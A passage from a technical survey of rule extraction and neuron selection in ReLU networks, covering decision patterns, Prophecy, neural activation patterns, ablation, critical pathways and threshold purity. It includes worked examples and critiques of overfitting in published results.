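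Similar inputs produce similar activation patterns. He and colleagues recorded only which neurons were on or off, not the sizes of their activations. They then classified each new image by looking up the recorded images with the most similar patterns. For wide networks with one hidden layer, this method classified more than 90% of MNIST images correctly. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small color photographs, it was right only about half the time, but this was close to the networks' own accuracy. The on-off states therefore retain most of the information that separates the classes, and extracting a useful rule means finding the few states that a whole group of inputs shares.

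### Decision patterns

Gopinath and colleagues define a decision pattern as a choice of some neurons that must be on and some that must be off, with all other neurons left free. An input $x$ satisfies the pattern $\sigma$ if all of these conditions hold:

$$\sigma(x) = \bigwedge_{N \in \mathrm{on}(\sigma)} N(x) > 0 \;\;\wedge \bigwedge_{N \in \mathrm{off}(\sigma)} N(x) = 0$$

Here $N(x)$ is the activation of neuron $N$ for input $x$. The pattern becomes a rule if every input that satisfies it leads to the same result, such as a prediction of class 1.

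The activation signature of an input is the decision pattern that specifies whether each neuron is on or off for that input. For (1, −1), it is "P on, Q off, R on, S off". The support of a pattern is the probability that an input satisfies it, though in practice researchers count the inputs in a dataset that satisfy it.

A pattern is minimal if removing any neuron from it breaks the guarantee. "P on, Q off" is minimal for class 1. Without the condition on Q, the pattern would include (4, 3), which the network assigns to class 2. Without the condition on P, it would include (−1, 0), where the scores are tied.

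One way to find a minimal pattern is to start from the signature of a single input and remove conditions, using a verifier to check each time that the guarantee still holds. Gopinath and colleagues first remove conditions one layer at a time, starting with the last layer. When this breaks the guarantee, they restore that layer's conditions and try removing them one neuron at a time. For (1, −1), the conditions on R and S can be removed, but those on P and Q are both needed. The number of checks is at most the number of layers plus the number of neurons in the widest layer. Because the method follows only one sequence of removals, it may miss another pattern that covers more inputs.

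### When a pattern describes a convex region

Gopinath and colleagues prove that some decision patterns are equivalent to a list of linear conditions on the input. Their theorem requires that whenever a pattern includes a neuron, it also includes every neuron that feeds into it, directly or through other layers. Each neuron in the pattern then contributes one condition:

- If the neuron is on, $W \cdot x + b > 0$.
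- If the neuron is off, $W \cdot x + b \le 0$.

The numbers in $W$ and $b$ differ from neuron to neuron and come from the network's weights and biases. The proof works through the network layer by layer:

1. In the first layer, each neuron's sum is already a linear formula in the inputs. Its state therefore gives a linear condition.
2. Suppose we have such a formula for every neuron up to some layer, valid for all inputs that satisfy the pattern. A neuron in the next layer takes a weighted sum of their activations. The neurons that are off contribute zero, and those that are on contribute their formulas. A weighted sum of linear formulas is also linear, so the new neuron's state gives another linear condition.
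3. Repeating the second step covers the whole pattern, however many layers it spans.

Each condition cuts the input space along a flat boundary and keeps one side. What remains after all the cuts is convex.

The second step fails if the pattern doesn't specify whether one of the earlier neurons is active. That neuron might contribute either zero or the value of its formula, so no single linear condition describes the neuron it feeds into.

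Gopinath and colleagues use the term "input property" for a pattern that meets the theorem's requirement and guarantees an output. Input properties are easy to picture with two inputs, but with 784 pixels, each condition can involve every pixel, so a person may not be able to understand a region even if it is convex.

### Why a single layer gives a union of regions

Input properties often cover very few inputs, because a pattern that includes neurons in a later layer must also fix the state of every neuron in the earlier layers. Gopinath and colleagues therefore also look for layer properties, which fix only the states of neurons within one layer.

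The pattern "R on, S off" leaves P and Q free. Two rows in the table above match it, one with Q off and one with Q on. Each row describes a convex region, and the layer pattern covers both regions. In general, we can complete a layer pattern with every possible combination of states in the earlier layers. Each completed pattern describes one convex region, or none if no input produces it, and the layer pattern describes the union of these regions.

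The union doesn't have to be convex, or even in one piece. For example, the inputs (2, 1) and (−1, 0) both leave R and S off, but their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), turns S on.

Layer properties can therefore group together inputs that look quite different but that the network treats alike from that layer on. In the example, "R on, S off" covers every input in class 1, while "P on, Q off" misses (1, 0). But a layer pattern is harder to state in terms of the input. Gopinath and colleagues also warn that a pattern too close to the output may cover every input with that answer and so be uninformative. For example, "R on, S off" means almost the same as class 1 having the higher score.

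### Learning patterns from data

Searching for patterns with a verifier is slow, so Gopinath and colleagues also learn layer patterns from examples:

1. Run the network on many inputs, and record the on-off states in one layer along with the network's answer.
2. Fit a decision tree that predicts the answer from the states.
3. Keep the pure leaves, meaning those where the network gave the same answer for every training input. The path to each of these leaves is a decision pattern.
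4. Rank the patterns by support and test them on inputs that the tree has not seen.

A verifier can then try to prove, for each of the best patterns, that the network gives the expected answer on every input that satisfies it. Where that is too slow, Gopinath and colleagues suggest accepting a pattern if the network gives the expected answer on a large enough share of those inputs.

They demonstrate the method on the first layer of the small network, using five inputs:

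| Input | P | Q | Class 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | On | Off | Yes |
| (1, −1) | On | Off | Yes |
| (1, 0) | On | On | Yes |
| (4, 3) | On | On | No |
| (0, 1) | Off | On | No |

Their tree yields the same pattern for class 1 as before, "P on, Q off". The inputs (1, 0) and (4, 3) produce identical neuron states in this layer but have different answers, so their leaf is impure and the program discards it.

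The same data can easily yield a wrong rule. A tree that tested Q first would stop at "Q off", which is also pure on these five inputs. A pure leaf means only that the training data contain no counterexample, and this rule fails for (−1, 0), which isn't in the table.

### Tests on digits and aircraft

Gopinath and colleagues studied an MNIST network with ten layers of ten neurons and 60,000 training images. They list 22 input properties, each covering between 1 and 3,904 images, and half cover fewer than 20. Layer properties, which are patterns in a single layer, generally covered more images. Five of them fixed only six or seven neurons in one of the later layers, yet each covered between 3,075 and 5,333 images, out of roughly 6,000 per digit. The researchers also generated new images that satisfied the patterns. Images from an input property looked much alike, while images from a layer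 property showed the same digit written in different ways.

The second system was ACAS Xu, which advises drones on how to avoid collisions. It receives measurements such as the distance, direction and speed of another aircraft and outputs either "clear of conflict" or one of four kinds of turn. Gopinath and colleagues used 384,221 inputs to analyze one of its 45 networks, which has six hidden layers of 50 neurons each. Learning the patterns took about 45 seconds per layer.

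One pattern in the fifth layer covered about 109,000 inputs, or 28% of the total, all with the answer "clear of conflict". To relate this pattern to the input, the researchers took 5,532 of these inputs and also recorded the states of all earlier neurons. This gave 3,600 different input properties, on average fewer than two inputs per property. A compact rule about the neurons in one layer can therefore correspond to thousands of separate regions of the input space.

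They also fitted boxes inside some of the regions, with a range for each measurement. One box gives the rule that the advice is "clear of conflict" if the distance is between 31,900 and 37,976, the drone's own speed is between about 414 and 507, the other aircraft's speed is exactly 300, and two angles fall within given ranges. Experts on the system checked rules of this kind and found them valid. But this box covers only a small fraction of possible flight situations, because it allows only one speed for the other aircraft.

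The large pattern was also not typical. "Clear of conflict" is by far the most common answer in the data. For "weak left", the tree produced 776 patterns in the fifth layer, each covering fewer than five inputs on average. Across all five answers, that layer gave 6,084 patterns, too many for a person to read.

Gopinath and colleagues also used patterns to shorten the computation. If an input satisfies a reliable pattern halfway through the network, the program can return the predicted class and skip the remaining layers. They tested this on a more accurate, convolutional MNIST network, keeping patterns that were right for at least 98% of the matching images in a validation set. Applied at a layer with 4,608 neurons, the shortcut reduced running time by 22%. It also lowered accuracy from 99.43% to 99.03%, which means 97 errors per 10,000 images instead of 57.

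### Prophecy and real-valued thresholds

*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) turned the method into a general tool. The main change to the rules is that a condition can compare a neuron's activation with any number, not just zero. These conditions, such as "the activation of neuron 5 is above 2,202.6", are hidden predicates in the sense used earlier. The tree-learning program chooses the thresholds. Prophecy can also learn rules that predict whether the network's answer is correct, given examples of both right and wrong answers.

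Precision and recall measure how well such a rule works. Precision is the share of inputs satisfying the rule for which its conclusion is true. Recall is the share of inputs with that conclusion that satisfy the rule. Since Prophecy keeps only pure leaves, every rule has 100% precision on the training data, so only its precision on new data is informative.

The tool's developers demonstrated it on an MNIST network that ends in two fully connected layers, one with 32 neurons and one with 10. They give three example rules:

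| Conclusion | Conditions | Training images covered | Test precision | Test recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified as 2 | 15 on-off states in the 32-neuron layer | 917 | 94.7% | 18.4% |
| Correctly classified as 5 | 12 thresholds in the 10-neuron layer | 4,332 | 100% | 78.2% |
| Misclassified | 7 thresholds in the 32-neuron layer | 54 | 80% | 30% |

The rule for 5 has by far the best results, but it is also the least surprising. It uses the last layer, which has 10 neurons, one per digit. The rule requires a high activation for neuron 5 and mostly sets upper limits on the others, so it nearly restates how the network picks its answer. The rule for 2 uses an earlier layer, where a single pattern covers less than a fifth of the correctly classified 2s.

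### The CLIP trial

Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman also tried Prophecy on a much larger model, OpenAI's CLIP, which matches images with captions. They used it to classify 5,173 images as cars or trucks, and it was right about 98% of the time. They then looked for rules that predict whether CLIP's answer is right, using 400 images it classified correctly and 97 it didn't. For each image, they recorded all 263,168 activations at one point in the 18th layer.

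Learning the rules took 81 seconds. The results below include the F1 score, which combines precision and recall as $2PR/(P+R)$.

| Conclusion | Conditions | Training precision | Training recall | Test precision | Test recall | Test F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP is right | 6 | 100% | 92.3% | 67.0% | 69.0% | 68.0% |
| CLIP is wrong | 3 | 100% | 43.8% | 36.4% | 8.2% | 13.3% |

The test results don't support Gopinath and colleagues' claim that these rules show potential. The percentages imply that CLIP had classified 100 of the 149 test images correctly. Predicting "right" for every image would have a precision of 67.1%, a recall of 100% and an F1 score of 80%, which is better than the rule for correct classifications. The rule for errors applied to 11 test images and was correct for 4. Picking 11 images at random would find between 3 and 4 errors on average.

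The researchers also tried separate rules for cars and trucks. Test F1 scores were about 55% for correctly classified cars and 56% for correctly classified trucks, but only 8% for misclassified cars and 17% for misclassified trucks. Even the rules with the two higher scores may mostly distinguish cars from trucks rather than identify when CLIP goes wrong.

### Why the rules failed on new images

The training set had about 348 images, so there were more than 750 activations for every image. With that many to choose from, some will match the labels by luck. Suppose each activation were a coin flip, unrelated to whether CLIP is right. For a group of 17 images, the chance that a given activation matches all 17 labels would be 1 in 131,072, so about two of the 263,168 activations would match perfectly. A tree that has narrowed the data down to a small group can therefore almost always find a condition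 that makes the leaf pure, even if no activation carries any information about errors. With real activations, the tree has even more chances, because it can also choose the threshold.

*Multiple Comparisons in Induction Algorithms* (Jensen and Cohen, 2000) attributes overfitting in rule and tree learners to this kind of selection. The program scores many candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, which is partly due to luck. The more candidates it scores, the more luck is likely to have raised the highest score.

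Genetics researchers ran into the same problem with measurements of thousands of genes from a few dozen patients. *Merging microarray data, robust feature selection, and predicting prognosis in prostate cancer* describes a simulation with 60 samples in two groups and 6,200 variables, all random noise. In each of 20 simulated datasets, 8 to 11 variables were enough to separate the two groups perfectly. *Analysis of Gene Expression Data Using BRB-Array Tools* points out that such a model is useless on new data.

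The MNIST rules were more reliable because there were far more training examples than neurons. MNIST has 60,000 training images, and the layer behind the rule for the digit 2 has only 32 neurons, so a coincidence would have to hold for hundreds of images to produce a rule with that much support.

Randomization testing, as Jensen and Cohen call it, is a simple check for this problem. In the CLIP trial, it would mean shuffling the "right" and "wrong" labels among the training images and learning the rules again. If the shuffled labels also gave pure leaves with similar support, the 100% training precision would not be evidence that the original rules reflected a real pattern. The prostate cancer researchers shuffled the labels on real gene data and still got perfect classification on the training set, using about 13 genes on average. Using fewer neurons to build the tree can also help, but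 this requires a way to choose which ones to keep.

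## How are the neurons that matter for a decision found?

In the CLIP trial, the tree-learning program could choose among 263,168 activations, far too many for 348 images. Many methods avoid this problem by selecting a small set of neurons before building rules. They mainly use four criteria: how consistently a neuron is on or off for a class, whether a proof about the class fails without the neuron, how much the neuron adds to the result, and how the output changes when researchers switch the neuron off. These criteria measure different things and can select different neurons in the same network.

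### Neurons that are consistently on or off

The simplest criterion is frequency. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) define a neural activation pattern (NAP). Like a decision pattern, it requires the neurons in a set A to be on and those in a set D to be off.

A single pass through the training data is enough to find a pattern for a class. A parameter called δ (delta), which must be above 0.5 and at most 1, sets how consistent a neuron has to be:

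1. Run the network on every training input that has the class's label.
2. For each neuron, count the inputs that turn it on.
3. Put the neuron in A if its share of "on" is at least δ.
4. Put it in D if that share is at most 1 − δ.
5. Leave it free otherwise.

Here is an example with ten inputs and five neurons:

| Neuron | Inputs that turn it on | State required at δ = 1.00 | State required at δ = 0.90 |
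|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All ten | On | On |
| 2 | All except input 1 | Free | On |
| 3 | All except input 2 | Free | On |
| 4 | Only input 3 | Free | Off |
| 5 | Inputs 1 to 5 | Free | Free |

At δ = 1.00, the pattern has one condition and all ten inputs follow it. At δ = 0.90, it has four conditions. Inputs 1, 2 and 3 each break one of them, so only seven inputs follow the pattern.

Lowering δ therefore makes the pattern stricter, which is the opposite of what one might expect. A lower δ is more lenient toward each neuron, so more neurons qualify, but an input then has to meet more conditions at once. Geng and colleagues show the effect on MNIST. These are their results for the digit 0:

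| δ | Test images of 0 that follow the pattern (of 980) | Share | Images of other digits that follow it (of 9,020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 967 | 98.7% | 20 |
| 0.99 | 775 | 79.1% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 376 | 38.4% | 0 |
| 0.90 | 111 | 11.3% | 0 |

(At δ = 1.00, every training image of a 0 follows the pattern, but 13 of the test images don't.)

The table also shows the gap between 95% agreement for each neuron and 95% agreement for the whole pattern. The formal definition in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* requires a share δ of the inputs to follow the whole pattern. The algorithm checks each neuron separately, and its developers call it approximate.

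The gap could have been much wider. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, a follow-up study by Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), the pattern for 0 at δ = 0.99 contained 751 neurons, and 79.5% of the training images followed all of it. If each neuron had exceptions on exactly 1% of the images, independently of the others, only about 0.05% of the images would follow the whole pattern. Many neurons must therefore have fewer exceptions than δ allows, or the exceptions must fall mostly on the same unusual images.

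Frequency measures consistency within one class only. A neuron that is on for every image in the dataset therefore belongs to the NAP of every class, even though it doesn't help distinguish between the classes.

### Neurons that a proof requires

A verifier can sometimes prove that the network assigns the expected class to every input that follows a neural activation pattern (NAP), or at least to every such input within a set distance of a reference image. Geng and colleagues use these proofs to identify and remove unnecessary neurons from the NAP. Like a decision pattern, a NAP is minimal if removing any neuron from it would make the proof fail.

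A class can have several minimal NAPs of different sizes, so a minimal NAP isn't necessarily the smallest. If the proof fails for the full pattern, the class has no minimal NAP.

Their basic algorithm, Coarsen, removes the condition on one neuron at a time and restores it only if the proof fails without it. This resembles Gopinath and colleagues' search for minimal patterns, but Coarsen starts from the NAP of a class instead of the activation signature of one input. One pass is enough because removing more conditions only enlarges the region that the proof has to cover, so a condition that was needed early on will still be needed later.

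Coarsen needs about one verifier call per neuron, and each call can take minutes. StochCoarsen makes fewer calls by freeing a random group of neurons at once. If the proof still works, the group stays free. Otherwise, StochCoarsen tries another.

The groups must not be too large. Suppose that a proof requires 31 particular neurons and that each neuron keeps its condition with probability θ. The chance that all 31 keep theirs is $\theta^{31}$, which for θ = 0.5 is about 1 in 2 billion. For a pattern with $s$ required neurons, Geng and colleagues recommend

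$$\theta = e^{-1/s}$$

because the chance of success is then $1/e$, or about 37%, whatever the value of $s$. For 31 neurons, θ is about 0.97. Nobody knows $s$ in advance, so in practice the program lowers θ after each success and raises it after each failure.

OptAdvPrune hardly uses the verifier and relies instead on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make the network misclassify them. Suppose a pattern requires neurons 1, 2 and 4 to be on, and an adversarial example turns on neuron 1 but not 2 or 4. If the pattern dropped its conditions on both 2 and 4, the adversarial example would satisfy the pattern and the proof would fail, so at least one of the two conditions has to stay. The example isn't enough to determine which, so OptAdvPrune keeps both. It repeats this for many adversarial examples and combines the results.

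Geng and colleagues compared the algorithms on a breast cancer classifier with four layers of 32 neurons and an MNIST network with four layers of 256 neurons. The table gives results for one of the two diagnoses and for the digit 0. Coverage is the share of the class's test inputs that follow the pattern.

| | Cancer: neurons | Cancer: verifier calls | Cancer: coverage | Digit 0: neurons | Digit 0: verifier calls | Digit 0: coverage |
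|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original NAP | 102 | 1 | 81.4% | 751 | 1 | 71.5% |
| Coarsen | 31 | 102 | 95.4% | 480 | 751 | 98.8% |
| StochCoarsen | 42 | 47 | 92.3% | 532 | 33 | 93.0% |
| OptAdvPrune | 61 | 1 | 89.4% | 618 | 15 | 81.3% |

Coarsen gives the best patterns. For digit 0, it raises coverage by 27 percentage points while keeping the guarantee. StochCoarsen comes fairly close with less than a twentieth of the verifier calls.

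These numbers have some weaknesses. The verifier had five minutes per call, and if a call timed out, the neuron stayed in the pattern, so some of the 480 neurons may be unnecessary. OptAdvPrune is supposed to give an upper bound on the required neurons, but on the cancer network it missed 6 of the 31 that Coarsen kept. The paper's text also gives 43 neurons for OptAdvPrune on this network, while the table gives 61. For several other digits, the appendix repeats the figures for 0, 1 or 4, so it is safer to rely only on those three.

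Geng and colleagues also estimate that the region covered by the pattern for 0 became $10^8$ times larger. In the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image, a box grows that much if each side becomes 2.4% longer, so the coverage of test images is better evidence. A rule with 480 conditions is still far too long for anyone to read.

Current verifiers can't handle NAPs on networks as large as VGG-19, an image classifier with 8,192 neurons in its fully connected layers. Geng and colleagues therefore used OptAdvPrune to estimate which neurons matter, and tested the resulting patterns without proving them. They took correctly classified images that followed the pattern and made 100 adversarial versions of each. None of these versions followed the pattern, and none followed the original, larger NAPs either. The result for the smaller patterns is not very surprising, because OptAdvPrune had selected their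 neurons for reacting to adversarial examples from the same two kinds of attack.

### Neurons that add the most

Another way to choose neurons is to look at the sums inside the network, which *NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) does in two steps.

They first pick a layer and look for class-specific neurons, which are on in the NAP of one class and not in that of any other. One of their examples is a small network that classifies irises into three species. It has two hidden layers of 12 neurons each. These are the results for the second layer at δ = 0.95:

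| Species | Neurons that are on in the NAP | Class-specific neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Setosa | 4, 5, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11 | 4, 8, 9, 10, 11 |
| Versicolor | 1, 5, 7 | None |
| Virginica | 1, 3, 6 | 3, 6 |

Versicolor has no class-specific neurons because it shares neuron 1 with Virginica and neurons 5 and 7 with Setosa. The network can still recognize it, since a flower that turns on neither the Setosa nor the Virginica neurons is probably a Versicolor.

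The second step is to find the neurons in the previous layer that turn on each class-specific neuron. Geng and colleagues take the amount that each earlier neuron adds to the sum, which is its activation times the weight, and average it over the inputs of the class:

$$c_i = \frac{1}{|X_c|} \sum_{x \in X_c} w_i \, a_i(x)$$

Here $X_c$ is the set of inputs in the class, $a_i(x)$ is the activation of earlier neuron $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight on its connection. The program keeps the neurons with the highest averages.

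In the iris network, the top three first-layer neurons for Virginica's neuron 3 are 6, 5 and 8, and the top three for its neuron 6 are 6, 9 and 8. Because the two lists overlap, only four different neurons remain. The overlap is much larger in an MNIST network with 256 neurons per layer, where the digit 0 has 14 class-specific neurons. Their top-ten lists have 140 entries in total but contain only 17 different neurons.

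A high contribution doesn't necessarily help to distinguish a class. Suppose a class-specific neuron has a bias of −1 and receives the outputs of three earlier neurons, with these typical values:

| Earlier neuron | Weight | Activation in the class | Contribution | Activation in other classes | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 0.5 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| K | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| L | −1 | 2 | −2 | 4 | −4 |

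For the class, the sum is 3 + 2 − 2 − 1 = 2 and the neuron is on. For other classes, it is 3 + 0 − 4 − 1 = −2 and the neuron is off. J has the highest contribution but adds the same amount for every class. K and L each account for half of the difference of 4 between the two sums, although L ranks last.

Some methods take the other classes into account when selecting neurons for a target class. A simpler variant of NeuroLogic does this by ranking neurons by purity. *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) compares a neuron's contribution to the target class's score with its average contribution to the scores of all classes. This filters out neurons that raise every score equally.

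### Switching neurons off

In ablation, researchers switch off a neuron, run the network again and compare the outputs. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of methods for studying the inner workings of networks, describes two common versions. Zero ablation sets the neuron's activation to zero, and mean ablation replaces it with the neuron's average over the training data. According to the review, zeroing can cause disruptions that never happen in normal use. For example, if a neuron's activation is always between 4 and 6, setting it to zero gives the later layers a value they never received in training.

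An ablation result also needs a comparison, because removing enough neurons of any kind will damage a network. For example, *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) switched off 2,672 of the 36,864 neurons in one part of a small language model, chosen because they had counterparts in another model. It repeated the test with five random selections of other neurons, each matching the chosen set's number of neurons in each layer. The chosen neurons were disproportionately important.

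Measuring only overall accuracy after an ablation could hide its effects, because gains in one class can offset losses in another. In *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026), switching off class-specific neurons in an audio model changed how well it recognized particular genres of music, and the changes included improvements for country and pop. Switching off random neurons had no effect.

Ablation often gives different results from simpler measures of importance. In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) compared the size of each weight with the loss of accuracy after setting it to zero. (They call a single weight a "neuron", so their results are about connections.) At most about 25% of the largest tenth of the weights were also in the most important tenth, compared with 10% expected by chance. This casts doubt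 on older extraction methods that discarded small weights. Chen and colleagues also cite Morcos and colleagues, who ablated whole neurons and found that how selectively a neuron responds to a class doesn't predict how important it is to the network.

### Critical pathways

Some researchers look for a critical pathway rather than testing neurons one at a time. A critical pathway is a set of neurons running from the input to the output that accounts for the network's answer. *NeuCEPT* (2022) works backward from the output, defining a layer's critical neurons as those that determine the state of the critical neurons in the next layer. Other methods define the pathway as the smallest set of neurons that still produces the same output for a given input, and search for it by pruning the network.

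Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, found a serious flaw in the pruning approach, which is that removing one neuron can turn on another that was off. Suppose a neuron's activation is ReLU(2 − 3$a$), where $a$ is the activation of an earlier neuron. If $a$ is 1, the sum is −1 and the neuron is off. Pruning the earlier neuron sets $a$ to 0, so the sum becomes 2 and the neuron turns on. The pruned network may then reach the right answer through a neuron that contributed nothing to the original computation.

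To show how severe this problem can be, Khakzar and colleagues wrote a pruning program designed to find such neurons. On 1,000 images with VGG-16, a relative of VGG-19, it kept 10% of the neurons, and about 69% of those had been off in the original network. For an existing pruning method, the share was about 8% even with favorable settings. They recommend selecting neurons by their contribution to the output instead, because a neuron that is off then always gets a score of zero.

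Pathways also tend to depend on the exact inputs researchers used to find them. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) looked for small parts of an MNIST network that give nearly the same output scores as the whole network when all other neurons are set to zero. When they checked the match only on sample images, they needed an average of 12.6 neurons, but robustness to small changes in those images was only 19.2%. Requiring a proof for every such change raised the average to 15.8 neurons and robustness to 100%, but increased the search time from a third of a second to about ten minutes. These sets are much smaller than the 480-neuron NAP for the digit 0, but each applies only to small regions around a few images, while the NAP covers nearly a whole class.

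*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026), the newest work on pathways, separately measures each of the many paths through which an input affects the output. As long as no neuron switches on or off, a path's contribution is the change in the input multiplied by all the weights along the path. If a pixel changes from 0 to 2 and the weights are 0.5, 3 and −1, the contribution is 2 × 0.5 × 3 × (−1) = −3. Neurons do switch as the input changes, so Liu and colleagues divide the change from a blank image to the real one into small steps and add up the path's contributions across them. The contributions of all paths together equal the total change in the output.

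This method was applied to an MNIST network with three hidden layers of 128 neurons. One neuron in the first layer was strongly active for images of a 3 but added almost nothing to the score for 3. Many of the 128 × 128 = 16,384 paths from this neuron to that score had substantial effects, but the positive and negative effects almost exactly canceled out. For the same images, its paths to the score for 9 had effects of similar size that added up to a large positive total.

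A method based only on activity could easily select this neuron for the digit 3, while one based only on total contribution would leave it out. Neither would reveal the neuron's two opposing effects. It isn't clear how common such neurons are, because Liu and colleagues chose this one for being active without contributing much.

Paths don't make the explanation much shorter, either. The number of paths needed to reproduce the neuron's effects was similar to the number of later neurons needed. The share of paths needed was about 100 times smaller, but there are 16,384 paths and only 256 later neurons.

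### Where the criteria disagree

A very small example is enough to make the criteria contradict one another. Suppose a network has four neurons in its last hidden layer and computes this score:

$$\text{score} = \text{Constant} + 2 \times \text{Copy 1} + 2 \times \text{Copy 2} + 0 \times \text{Unused} - 6.5$$

It predicts class 1 if the score is above zero. Suppose also that every possible input produces one of the two sets of activations below, with equal frequency. The score is 2.5 for inputs in class 1 and −1.5 for all others.

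| Neuron | Activation in class 1 | Activation otherwise | Class-specific? | Contribution in class 1 | Effect of zero ablation | Effect of mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 5 | 5 | No | 5 | Network never predicts class 1 | None |
| Copy 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes | 2 | None | None |
| Copy 2 | 1 | 0 | Yes | 2 | None | None |
| Unused | 1 | 0 | Yes | 0 | None | None |

All four neurons are in the NAP for class 1. Contribution and zero ablation both single out Constant, although it carries no information about the input and could be part of the bias. The network tells the classes apart using only the two copies, but ablating either one changes no answers because the other is enough, so their importance shows only when both are ablated.

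Coarsen can keep a neuron that has no effect on the score. If it goes through the neurons in the order of the table, it frees Constant, Copy 1 and Copy 2, and keeps Unused. The proof is still correct, because every input that turns on Unused gets class 1. Unused correlates perfectly with the class because it responds to the same input features as the two copies.

The example shows that Geng and colleagues' claim that minimal NAPs identify causal links between neurons and predictions doesn't follow from the proof. The rule "IF Unused is on THEN class 1" has perfect fidelity and covers every input in class 1, but adjusting that neuron wouldn't change the network's behavior.

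The criteria also treat inactive neurons differently. In Gopinath and colleagues' small network, the pattern "P on, Q off" needs its condition on Q to guarantee class 1, even though Q contributes nothing when it is off and zeroing it has no effect. A NAP can include such a neuron, but a ranking by contribution would leave it out.

Redundancy is a particular problem for ablation. Liu and colleagues point out that when researchers remove one component of a language model, others often compensate, so a component with a large direct effect can seem unimportant. One remedy is the Shapley value, which averages the effect of adding a neuron over all combinations of the other neurons. If an answer depends on at least one of two neurons being on, removing just one has no effect, but each has a Shapley value of one half. Researchers usually have to approximate Shapley values because there are so many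 combinations.

Removing neurons one at a time can also make them look more necessary than they are. Hadad and colleagues give an example in which a network takes the XOR of three components that output $x_2$, $x_1$ and $x_1$. XOR is true if an odd number of its inputs are true, so the two copies of $x_1$ cancel out and the result is always $x_2$. Removing either copy alone breaks the network, but removing both leaves the result unchanged. Coarsen's proofs avoid this problem because freeing more neurons can never repair a failed proof. Ablation has no such guarantee in general, so a thorough test has to include groups of neurons. Testing every group is rarely possible, and Hadad and colleagues stopped at groups of three components when they searched for groups whose removal breaks a network.

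## How are neurons turned into predicates and predicates into rules?

Rules are built from statements that are true or false, so the numbers that neurons output must first be converted. NeuroLogic chooses a threshold for each selected neuron, records which neurons reach their thresholds for each training input, and joins the recorded combinations into a rule in disjunctive normal form (DNF). A decision tree can then shorten the rule.

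### Choosing a threshold

A hidden predicate states that a neuron's activation is at least some number $t$. NeuroLogic looks for the $t$ that best separates one class from all the others, and measures the separation with purity:

$$\text{purity}(t) = \frac{|\{x \in X_c : a(x) \ge t\}|}{|X_c|} + \frac{|\{x \in X_o : a(x) < t\}|}{|X_o|}$$

Here $X_c$ is the set of inputs in the class, $X_o$ is the set of all other inputs, and $a(x)$ is the neuron's activation. If the neuron reaches the threshold for 90 of the 100 inputs in a class and stays below it for 270 of the 300 others, its purity is 90/100 + 270/300 = 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8.

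A perfect threshold has a purity of 2. If the threshold is so low that every input reaches it, the purity is 1 + 0 = 1, and if no input reaches it, the purity is 0 + 1 = 1. The best threshold for a neuron therefore never scores below 1. (Purity minus 1 is Youden's index, which medical researchers use to choose cutoffs for diagnostic tests.)

Both groups count equally, whatever their size, which helps with rare classes. If a class has 10 of 1,000 inputs, a predicate that is never true agrees with the class labels 99% of the time, but its purity is only 1.

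Finding the best threshold is easy, because purity changes only when the threshold passes an activation that some input produced. A program can simply try the recorded values. Take a neuron with activations of 0.6, 1.9, 2.4 and 3.1 for the four inputs in a class, and 0, 0, 0.4, 0.9 and 2.0 for five other inputs:

| Threshold | Class inputs at or above | Other inputs below | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
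| 0 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 5 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 1.40 |
| 0.6 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 5 | 1.60 |
| 0.9 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 5 | 1.35 |
| 1.9 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 5 | 1.55 |
| 2.0 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 5 | 1.30 |
| 2.4 | 2 of 4 | 5 of 5 | 1.50 |
| 3.1 | 1 of 4 | 5 of 5 | 1.25 |

The best threshold is 0.6, which gives a purity of 1.6. Testing only whether the neuron is on would give the same result as a threshold of 0.4, with a purity of 1.4. But a threshold of 1.9 is almost as good as 0.6, and with so few inputs, one more example could change the choice.

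### What purity misses

Half of the inputs that satisfy a predicate can belong to other classes even when its purity is high. In the example with 400 inputs, 90 inputs from the class and 30 others satisfy the predicate, so 75% of the inputs that satisfy it belong to the class. With ten classes of equal size, as in digit recognition, the same purity of 1.8 would bring that share down to 50%, because 10% of the nine other classes is as many inputs as 90% of one class.

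Combining predicates helps with this. If the errors of two such predicates were independent, 81% of the class and 1% of the other inputs would satisfy both. The purity of the combination would still be 1.8, but 90% of the inputs that satisfy both would now belong to the class.

Purity also does not capture neurons whose low activation indicates a class. Neuron L in the previous section typically had an activation of 2 for the class and 4 for everything else. The predicate "the activation is below 3" would separate the two groups perfectly, but no predicate of the form "at least $t$" has a purity above 1 for that class.

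When Geng and colleagues applied NeuroLogic to a language model, the shortened rules rarely contained NOT. They take this as a sign that the neurons work as selective filters, which respond to particular inputs rather than suppress irrelevant ones. But a method that ranks neurons by purity favors neurons with high activation for the class, so it would tend to produce rules without NOT anyway.

A neuron can also have high purity by chance, just as leaves like those in the CLIP trial can be pure by chance. Recomputing purity on inputs not used to choose the neuron or its threshold would expose such cases.

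### Combining the predicates

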